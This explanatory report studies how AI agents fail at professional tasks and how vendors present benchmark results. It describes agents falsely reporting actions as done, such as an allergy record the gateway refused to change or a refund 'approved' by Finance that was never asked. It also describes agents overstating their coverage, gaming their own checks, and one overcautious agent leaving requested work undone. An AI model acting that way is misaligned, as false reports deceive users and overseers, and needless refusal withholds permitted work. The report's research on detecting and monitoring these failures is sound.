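An agent's report on its own work can make its errors harder to notice. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents say and do when they can't or shouldn't carry out a request as written. Era, made by the company Eon, generates an imaginary company with simulated business software, including Salesforce (customer records), Zendesk (support tickets) and Slack (chat). Agents could read everything, but a gateway blocked and recorded every change they attempted. In most tasks, the gateway notified the agent that the attempt was refused and nothing had changed.

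In October 2026, researchers ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks. A program flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each one. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) broke a rule. The largest group, 290 runs, contained a false claim about an action or a record.

In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record for a clinic's support ticket and confirm the update to the clinic. The gateway refused the change, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent still told the clinic that the record had been updated. In another task, nine models told a customer that a file had arrived when none had.

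The 290 runs are about 13% of all answered runs, but agents would probably make fewer such claims in ordinary work, where most changes go through. But the count may be too low for the situations tested, because each run counts under only one kind of violation and people didn't read the runs that the program had passed. The researchers also excused agents that sent a change and a message about it at the same moment, before they could know that the change would fail, although the message would still have misled a real clinic.

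Such claims are hard to discover because they leave no wrong entry behind. The allergy record is unchanged, so an audit of recent changes would find nothing. Someone has to know that the record should have changed and check it.

### How often a failed run ends in a claim of success

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, measures how often agents fail at long professional tasks, but not how often they claim success after failing. More than 250 experts helped collect its 1,490 tasks, which span 55 fields. In June 2026, the best system, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 24.0% of the public tasks. Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, lists newer scores of 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

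Sun and colleagues used language models to sort Claude Opus 4.7's failures by cause. In 27% of them, the agent had stopped early, left out a deliverable or used the wrong format, which a client would probably notice on opening the files. Another 61% came from a wrong method, missing expert knowledge or invented data, and it may take an expert to notice those errors.

In one published task, an agent had to settle disagreements between two readers of nine chest X-rays. The agent filled in all three required tables for all nine patients, but its log shows that it examined only a few of the images in detail. It scored one third. The finished tables did not show which decisions were based on an image.

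Turing, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, examined nearly 3,000 failed attempts at Terminal-Bench 3, a test of technical work done through typed commands. In 65.4% of them, the agent ran its own checks, read the results as a pass and declared success. Agents ran checks about as often in successful attempts (76.4%) as in failed ones (76.8%), so running a check did not predict success. The most common cause of failure was misreading the problem, which usually leads an agent to write a check that tests the wrong thing.

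*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that how often agents claim success after failing depends heavily on the setting. In simulated customer service, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures in most areas, but only 3% in telecom support. The simulated telecom customers could also act on the system, so perhaps they noticed when a repair hadn't worked. Programming agents that assessed their own work and gave an explicit verdict claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

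Agents also overstate how thoroughly they have worked. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents and compared their reports with logs of the files they had opened. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. More than half of all reports were therefore misleading. Runs with misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file.

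### Errors planted in 416 clinical runs

Researchers can plant errors to find out which ones a checking system misses. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this in November with a simulated hospital records system. The study began with 193 runs known to be correct, most by agents and some scripted. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient.

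Three kinds of checker then looked for the errors. The benchmark's original grader compares the agent's answers and orders with known solutions. A separate rule-based program checks the agent's steps, for example whether it looked up a patient's potassium level before ordering potassium. The third checker is a majority vote of six open AI models, based on the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it received. The table shows the share of errors each one caught.

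| Planted error | Original grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the lab result | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required lab check skipped | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Clinical value misreported | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but not taken | 100% | 100% | 90% |
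| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All 416 errors | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The original grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped the laboratory check, because skipping it changed neither the order nor the answer. The order happened to be right for that patient, but an agent that orders potassium without checking the level could seriously harm another patient.

Together, the rule-based checker and the AI judges caught 97% of the errors without using the known solutions, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient. Misreported values were the hardest to catch. Between them, the checker and the judges caught every other kind of error in the table, so the missing 3% must all be misreported values. That means they missed 11 to 14 of the 60 misreported values, or about one in five. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge had noted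 that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed it.

The 97% is probably higher than a hospital could expect. The tasks were short, each faulty run had a single error, and Ghafouri chose which kinds of error to plant. Correct runs were included only if they passed the rule-based checker, so the study can't show how often the checker would flag correct work.

False alarms matter because a reviewer who gets too many will start to ignore warnings. If one run in 20 is faulty, 63% of the best judge's warnings would be real, but that falls to 25% if one run in 100 is faulty. So as an agent becomes more accurate, each warning from the same judge is less likely to be real.

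### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Companies often respond to concerns about agents' errors by promising that a person will review the work. Experiments with doctors suggest that reviewers accept much of the wrong advice they see. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 test images.

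| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, which should have made attentive readers suspicious. They would have had much less reason to suspect a product that is wrong once in 100 images.

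Training people to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Those who got sound advice throughout scored about 85% on average, while those who got advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered the average score on them by about 23 points.

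Both experiments are small and use written cases or single images. They don't show how well a doctor would review an agent's work on a full patient record, which takes longer to check and which doctors are probably more tempted to skip checking. The evidence about lawyers is mostly indirect. For example, hundreds have filed invented citations that a quick search would have exposed.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious has a drawback, because they also reject good advice. The physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues often left GPT-5.4's sound recommendations out of their plans. A reviewer who distrusts everything will catch more errors but lose much of the benefit of using the agent.

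### Checking against something other than the agent's account

Review works better when the reviewer has evidence that didn't come from the agent. In Ghafouri's study, AI judges that saw only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and they flagged faulty runs no more often than correct ones when the error hadn't changed the answer. When judges could also see the agent's actions and the records system's replies, they flagged those faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than the correct originals.

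Showing the judge the agent's own reasoning did not improve results overall, and it lowered the detection of misreported values by 18 points. A plausible explanation can evidently persuade a judge that a wrong number is right. Human reviewers may be just as easy to persuade, and if so, they would have reason to read the lab result before the agent's account of it.

AI judges did far worse in Advani's study, where they had to recognise false claims of success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on customer service, and they reached only 0.54 on the programming agents' logs. They relied on signs such as confident closing language instead of verified changes. A simple statistical program that looks for telltale words and actions scored 0.83 and 0.95 on the same two tests. It found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge while raising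 the same number of flags. A company would have to train such a program on its own runs, with known outcomes, to expect similar results.

The best evidence that an agent made a change is often in the system it was supposed to change. Sadon and colleagues advise companies to treat an agent's "done" as an unverified claim, keep a log outside the model, and look up the record after the agent reports a change. For the allergy correction, ordinary software could compare the stored allergy with the requested one in a fraction of a second, and no reviewer would have to judge how convincing the agent sounds.

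Adding checks for known errors can catch more of agents' mistakes. The rule-based checker in Ghafouri's study caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong clinical codes, because it had rules only for the former. Adding more judges helps less than adding a different kind of check. On the same measure, the best single judge separated faulty from correct runs by 81 points, and combining all six judges raised this only to about 85 because their mistakes largely overlapped.

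A company can also measure its reviewers' miss rate by planting errors in the work they check, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. Without such a test, the company knows how many errors its reviewers caught but not how many there were. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, and someone must remove any that the reviewers miss before the work goes out.

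### Handing over the right cases

Nobody can check everything an agent does with equal care, so much depends on which cases it escalates to a qualified person. It is worth escalating a case when

chance of error × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of a missed error > cost of the review

If a review costs $50, a missed error costs $5,000 and the reviewer catches half of the errors, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 2%. To apply this rule, the agent needs a fairly accurate estimate of that chance. The AI judges in Ghafouri's study stated their confidence in each verdict. After Ghafouri corrected for judges that had misread the scale, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss 120B to 19 for the smaller gpt-oss 20B, a gap that makes a 2% threshold useless.

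The programming agents that Turing examined were even worse at flagging their own mistakes. They hedged or pointed out a gap in 7.1% of their successful attempts but only 3.7% of their failed ones. Someone who reviewed only the attempts with a warning would have seen about one in 27 of the failures, and would have found more by reviewing the same number of attempts at random. However, these agents were writing final reports, and might have done better if they had been told clearly when to hand over a case.

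In the test with GP patients, Claude Opus 4.7 could refer patients to a specialist but failed to refer two thirds of those who needed one. An agent can also make up a decision that a person should make. In the Era test, a customer demanded a full refund after an outage, and one model replied that Finance had approved it. The model had never contacted Finance, and no record showed an approval.

Newer models sometimes get this right. When planted Slack messages said that a solved support ticket had been reopened, 16 of the 19 models reported it as open in at least one run. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't in any of its three runs, and in one it pointed out that the ticket's history showed no reopening, which is what a reviewer needs to settle the matter quickly. GPT-6 Astra broke no rules in 33 runs on patient tickets and refunds but broke some in 12 of 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents,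 so a model's good conduct in one department is weak evidence that it will behave well in another.

Agents can also be too cautious to be useful. Amazon's Nova Pro broke rules about as rarely as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it did the task correctly in only 30 of 122 answered runs, compared with 88 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra. In another 64 runs, Nova Pro broke no rule but didn't do what the user asked. If an agent hands most of its cases to reviewers, they have little time for each, and the share of errors they miss is likely to rise again.

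## Why vendor claims leave failures out

To decide how closely to check an agent's work, a company needs to know roughly how often the agent fails. Many buyers will look first at material published by vendors, the companies that sell AI models or products built on them. Litil Labs complains that every new model comes with a press release boasting about some benchmark, but that these releases don't show whether the model can do a lawyer's actual job.

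The complaint that vendors leave failures out is only partly fair, because they publish many scores, some of them far below 100%. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reported a score of 72.6% on a test of operating desktop software, which can be read as a failure rate of 27.4%. Buyers more often lack the figure they need for their own work. The table gives five examples. The first comes from a September 2026 OpenAI page presenting GPT-6 Astra to businesses, and the second from OpenAI's customer story *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Earlier sections introduced the other three.

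| Product | Claim | What a buyer still can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra for businesses | Unintended outcomes 89% less often than with GPT-5.6 Sol | How often they happen |
| GPT-6 Astra in Harvey's legal software | "Substantial improvements" in formatting and awareness of context | How large the improvements are, and what the drafts still omit |
| Doctronic's prescription renewals | 97% agreement with doctors, no adverse events | Whether any of the other 3% could have been dangerous |
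| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Average timing error of 0.96 seconds | How late the slowest responses are |
| Databricks' Genie | 52.8% of questions about Treasury accounts answered correctly | How it would do with another organisation's records |

Genie's figure is the most useful of the five because it is a plain success rate on a test that Databricks describes. The Harvey story includes no failure rate or test conditions, and neither OpenAI page lists any work that GPT-6 Astra shouldn't do.

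The 89% is a reduction relative to GPT-5.6 Sol in an internal test of what OpenAI calls the hardest business scenarios, such as exposing confidential information or deleting data. It doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra still did something unintended, which would be 5.5% of cases if Sol's rate was 50%, but 0.22% if Sol's was 2%. A reader can work out only that Astra's rate was at most 11%, because Sol's can't have been above 100%. Eon's test of company agents recorded that GPT-6 Astra broke a rule in 12 of 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents. That test was also designed to provoke failures, but a buyer can see how often they occurred.

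*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a wider survey published by Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, found similar gaps in the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. It found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. The index covers safety rather than the quality of professional work, and it can't distinguish companies that ran no tests from those that didn't publish their results.

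### First place with 20.8%

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released an updated version of its legal product. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) gives the new version's rank in its title, first heading and opening sentence. The new version came first on Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of long legal assignments that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey.

Astra for Law does beat its rivals, as the headline claims, but its winning score was 20.8%, which means it failed about four tasks in five. Artificial Analysis publishes the score, but a lawyer who reads only the headline can't tell whether the system is good enough to use without close review.

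A product's rank also depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis counts 0.03 material hallucinations per task for Astra for Law at its maximum effort setting. The general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same rate at medium effort, as does the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at high effort. A firm mainly worried about invented statements might therefore gain little from the specialised product.

For two other legal benchmarks, OpenAI's post uses the weaker phrase "top performer". The phrase is reasonable for Legal Research Bench, where the top five models were within one point of each other in early November, but several vendors could truthfully use it too.

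### Credit for most of the work

In June 2026, *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* (Morano, 2026) described a model that Harvey had trained with Applied Compute as "the most capable legal AI to date". The claim was based on the model's criterion pass rate on Harvey's benchmark, which had risen from 85.3% to 91.3%. The share of assignments completed is much lower than the share of criteria met. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 met 91.0% of the criteria at Artificial Analysis but scored 7.2%, though that score also penalises hallucinations.

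The same improvement can sound small or large. Training raised the pass rate by six percentage points, which means it cut the missed criteria by 41%, from 14.7% to 8.7%. Buyers can learn little from a relative gain unless they know the starting point. When OpenAI launched Astra for Law, for example, it reported that the product found 24% more of the relevant court decisions than GPT-6 Astra with web search alone. That could mean a rise from 50% to 62%, or from 20% to about 25%, which would still leave a lawyer to do most of the search.

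### Right once and right every time

A vendor can also report how often an agent succeeds on one attempt, or on the best of several, even though the customer needs it to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference on questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

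The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three close variants, in which the researchers changed details such as names or the layout of a picture. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools. The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, 16 answers in total.

A single mistake lowers this measure sharply. Suppose a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in one family, for a single-try accuracy of 95.8%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts at the question it got wrong once, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the model's consistency on that family is 5 in 15, or 33.3%.

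The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Each got at least one of the 16 answers right in every family, so a vendor could truthfully report 100%. But they got all 16 right in only 85.8% of families on average, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of families with at least one right answer was 80 percentage points higher than the share with all 16 right.

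As on ShellBench, the leading models' errors are concentrated in a small part of the test. This helps a customer who can find out which questions cause errors and avoid giving them to the model, but the average score for the whole test doesn't identify those questions.

The 85.8% probably understates how consistent these models are on easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several older models had got it wrong at least once. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that works only with text may be more consistent. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three in four people could solve. Nobody measured how consistently the same person answers.

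### Choosing the test

Vendors can usually choose which of several accurate results to lead with. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a trial by Legora, a company that sells AI software to law firms. Its agent had to check every figure in a set of draft accounts against the supporting files, 41 documents in all. With GPT-6 Astra, the agent found all four errors that Legora had planted, including a £500,000 gap in the note on revenue. It also got right every check that the previous model had, and completed about 50 more.

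Legora reported an improvement of nearly 40% on this work and an average improvement of about 3% across all the tasks in its own benchmark. The 40% makes the better headline, but a firm that wants help with contracts should expect something closer to 3%.

Four planted errors are also too few to show how reliable the agent is. An agent that catches 47% of such errors would find all four about one time in twenty. And a firm would need to know how often the agent flags correct figures, because somebody has to investigate every warning.

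Legora (2026) built its benchmark to run real legal cases inside the same system its customers use. The results are therefore more relevant to those customers than a test of the model alone, but the seller chose the tasks, the harness and the measure. One safeguard is to include tests that somebody else designed. Harvey did this with a later model, and reported that the model substantially outperformed its base model on two tests it had not been trained on, a corporate law test from Mercor and a contract-editing test from Crosby.

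Even within one subject, the choice of test can decide whether a model looks excellent or poor. Gemini 4 Argon scores 88.3% on LegalBench, an older collection of short legal reasoning tasks, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026). It completes only 27.1% of the assignments with client files that Vals AI also runs. It takes about 13 seconds to answer a LegalBench question and about 29 minutes to finish one of those assignments. A vendor can honestly cite the LegalBench score to show that its model knows the law, but a firm that wants finished memos needs the score on the assignments.

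Reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Artificial Lawyer gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, the Berkeley-led test of long professional tasks. Snorkel AI lists 34.2%. The benchmark can give partial credit for incomplete tasks, so one figure may be an average score and the other the share of tasks completed. The harness or the set of tasks may also differ. A buyer who sees either number without knowing how it was measured can't tell whether the agent finishes most of its work or about a third.

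### Preparation that somebody still has to do

OpenAI wrote on its September page for businesses that companies could put GPT-6 Astra to work "without extensive preparation or engineering work". Part of this claim is well founded. The model can operate ordinary desktop programs, so a company may no longer need engineers to connect each program to it.

Connecting the programs is only part of the preparation. The tests on old records showed that agents do much better when they can search documents that explain the data. A company that has such documents may need to do little more than give the agent access to them. If nobody ever wrote down what code 7 in the ledger means, somebody has to do that first, whichever model the company buys.

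OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the product as GPT-6 Astra combined with settings, tools and context for professional legal work. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that the additions include a search index covering US court decisions, statutes and regulations at more than 230 million web addresses. OpenAI compared Astra for Law with GPT-6 Astra using web search alone, both at their highest reasoning effort, on 200 private questions from Legal Research Bench. Astra for Law answered 54% correctly, and GPT-6 Astra answered 38.7% correctly.

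(The second figure isn't a whole number of questions out of 200. It does match 232 out of 600, so OpenAI may have averaged three runs.)

Preparation therefore improved the model's result by about 15 percentage points, even though the model supposedly needs little of it. OpenAI did this part of the preparation once for all its legal customers, so they don't each have to repeat it. But its engineers have also been working inside individual law firms to build tools around each firm's own material. At Sullivan & Cromwell, for instance, they helped build an analyser that uses the firm's negotiating playbooks and earlier contracts to review new deals.

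### Limits in the terms of use

Vendors often put warnings about unsuitable uses in their terms and not in their advertising. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promises that the model will handle demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment", while the terms discussed earlier leave much of the responsibility for legal and medical advice to a licensed professional. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to others.

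Terms of use are a poor way to inform buyers. When OpenAI reworded its policy in October 2025, some lawyers thought it had banned legal advice and celebrated, although ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for anyone who asked. If lawyers can misread the policy, tenants and small businesses are unlikely to learn from it which questions are risky.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

The simplest reason is that a vendor with "fails four tasks in five" on its product page will lose sales to a competitor that leaves out its failure rate, even if the competitor's product is worse. Vendors could be frank more easily if they all had to publish the same measure of failure.

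Vendors can currently decline to have their results published, even after a test is over. Vals AI (2025) reported results for Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT in its October 2025 comparison of legal research tools. At least one large vendor also took part but didn't want its results made public, according to an analysis by Artificial Lawyer in Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*. The analysis doesn't name the company.

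The report suggests some reasons a vendor might withdraw. It came out three months after the test, and vendors have complained that such scores are out of date by the time they appear. A company could also object that the tasks suited its rivals better, or that the test ignored the features around its model. But the delay affected the vendors that stayed in equally, and the objection about tasks is odd coming from a company that sells legal research. Perhaps the most convincing explanation is that a well-known brand has more to lose than a small one if it finishes even one point behind.

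When vendors with low scores withdraw, the published average overstates how well the products perform. Suppose six equally good products would each average 75% in the long run, and chance moves a single test result up or down by about three points. If every vendor that scored below 75% withdrew, the published results would average about 77.4%. Nobody outside the study knows how the missing vendor scored, so it is impossible to say whether this happened in 2025.

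Vendors may also know less about their own failures than outsiders assume. Riley reports that eligible law firms, which have to protect their clients' secrets, can have OpenAI keep none of the data they send through its API. OpenAI's staff also don't review what ChatGPT Enterprise customers do by default. These protections are necessary, but they keep OpenAI from studying many of the mistakes its product makes in real legal work.

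Customers know more about these mistakes but have their own reasons not to publicise them. OpenAI (2026) presents the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin as a success, and the figures at the top of the story are about use and speed. Among employees with access, 87% actively use ChatGPT, and selected checks for conflicts of interest, clients' identities and money laundering now take five minutes instead of three to eight hours. How many problem clients these checks miss matters much more than how fast they are. A firm that had missed one would be unlikely to let its supplier disclose it.

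Measuring failure properly is expensive as well. In May 2026, Grupen and colleagues paid about $51 per legal task to run Claude Opus 4.7, so one pass through Harvey's 120 private tasks would cost about $6,100. Expert time costs far more. The 413 questions in Legal Research Bench each took about four hours of attorney time, or about 1,650 hours in total before grading. Even simple questions need a lot of checking. When Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families of questions that most people could answer, they discarded 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults.

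Vendors with large budgets can afford to measure failure rates, and AI judges reduce the cost, so expense better explains why a small start-up doesn't publish them than why OpenAI or Google doesn't. Those larger companies can still fairly argue that if a failure rate takes three months to measure, it may describe a model they no longer sell.

### Vendors that publish low scores

Some vendors publish unflattering results anyway. In their first report on Harvey's benchmark, Grupen and colleagues reported 7.1% for the best model and between 0.8% and 5.4% for four others. They included the cost and time per task, explained the grading, and concluded that the best models "cannot yet deliver complete legal work product". OpenAI reported 54% for Astra for Law, which means the product got nearly half of the questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* comes from researchers at Google and tests Google's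 own models among others.

Low scores can also serve a vendor's interests. Harvey tested other companies' models in a basic harness, not the product it sells. It argues in its report that no single model is enough and that law firms will need systems that combine several, which supports buying a product like Harvey's. This doesn't make the 7.1% less accurate, but customers can't infer much from it about how often Harvey's own product fails.

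Others also argue from failure. HAQQ (2026) tested ten models on 300 legal prompts and reported that 24% of the answers misstated the law they relied on. HAQQ presents this result as the whole case for adding software that verifies citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, so some of the 24% may be grading errors. In *OpenAI’s Usage Policies Update and the Case for Legal-Specific AI*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, used OpenAI's policy change in much the same way.

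A commercial interest is a reason to examine the method, whether the source is a critic or a vendor. Harvey has published most of its benchmark's tasks, and outsiders have used them to repeat and extend its tests. That makes its low scores much easier to trust than a percentage from a test that nobody else can inspect. Careful evaluators also warn readers when their own scores aren't directly comparable, as Artificial Analysis (2026) did for the newer version of Harvey's benchmark in a note added to its July results.

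### What regulators have done about false claims

American regulators acted against false claims about professional AI before agents became as capable as they are now. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn former subscribers about the product's limits. The final order, from early 2025, bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

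The same month, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

To support a claim of fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries with 95% confidence, a vendor would need about 300,000 summaries in a row without one. A hospital could have calculated this with the rule of three before it bought the software.

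A 2025 case shows how choosing a favourable test can lead to a false claim. Workado advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had trained the underlying model to classify academic writing, and independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text, slightly better than chance.

The lawsuits of 2026 concern other kinds of deception and don't depend on benchmark scores. Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI is about a chatbot that claimed to have a medical licence, and the eight states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults.

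These cases restrict the companies involved and are a warning to others not to invent numbers, but they do less to prevent true claims that omit the failure rate, such as the claim that OpenAI's system came first on Harvey LAB-AA. American consumer law also covers misleading omissions, so a regulator could still object to a true claim that gives buyers a false impression. The false impression would be hard to show when the buyer is a large law firm and the missing score is on a public website, but easier when the buyer is a tenant facing eviction.

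The Pieces settlement comes closest to giving buyers what they need. It requires Pieces to explain what any accuracy measure it advertises means and how it calculated the figure, and to tell customers about harmful uses it knows of. Under similar terms, OpenAI would have to publish its 89% with the number of cases in the test and the number in which GPT-6 Astra did something unintended.
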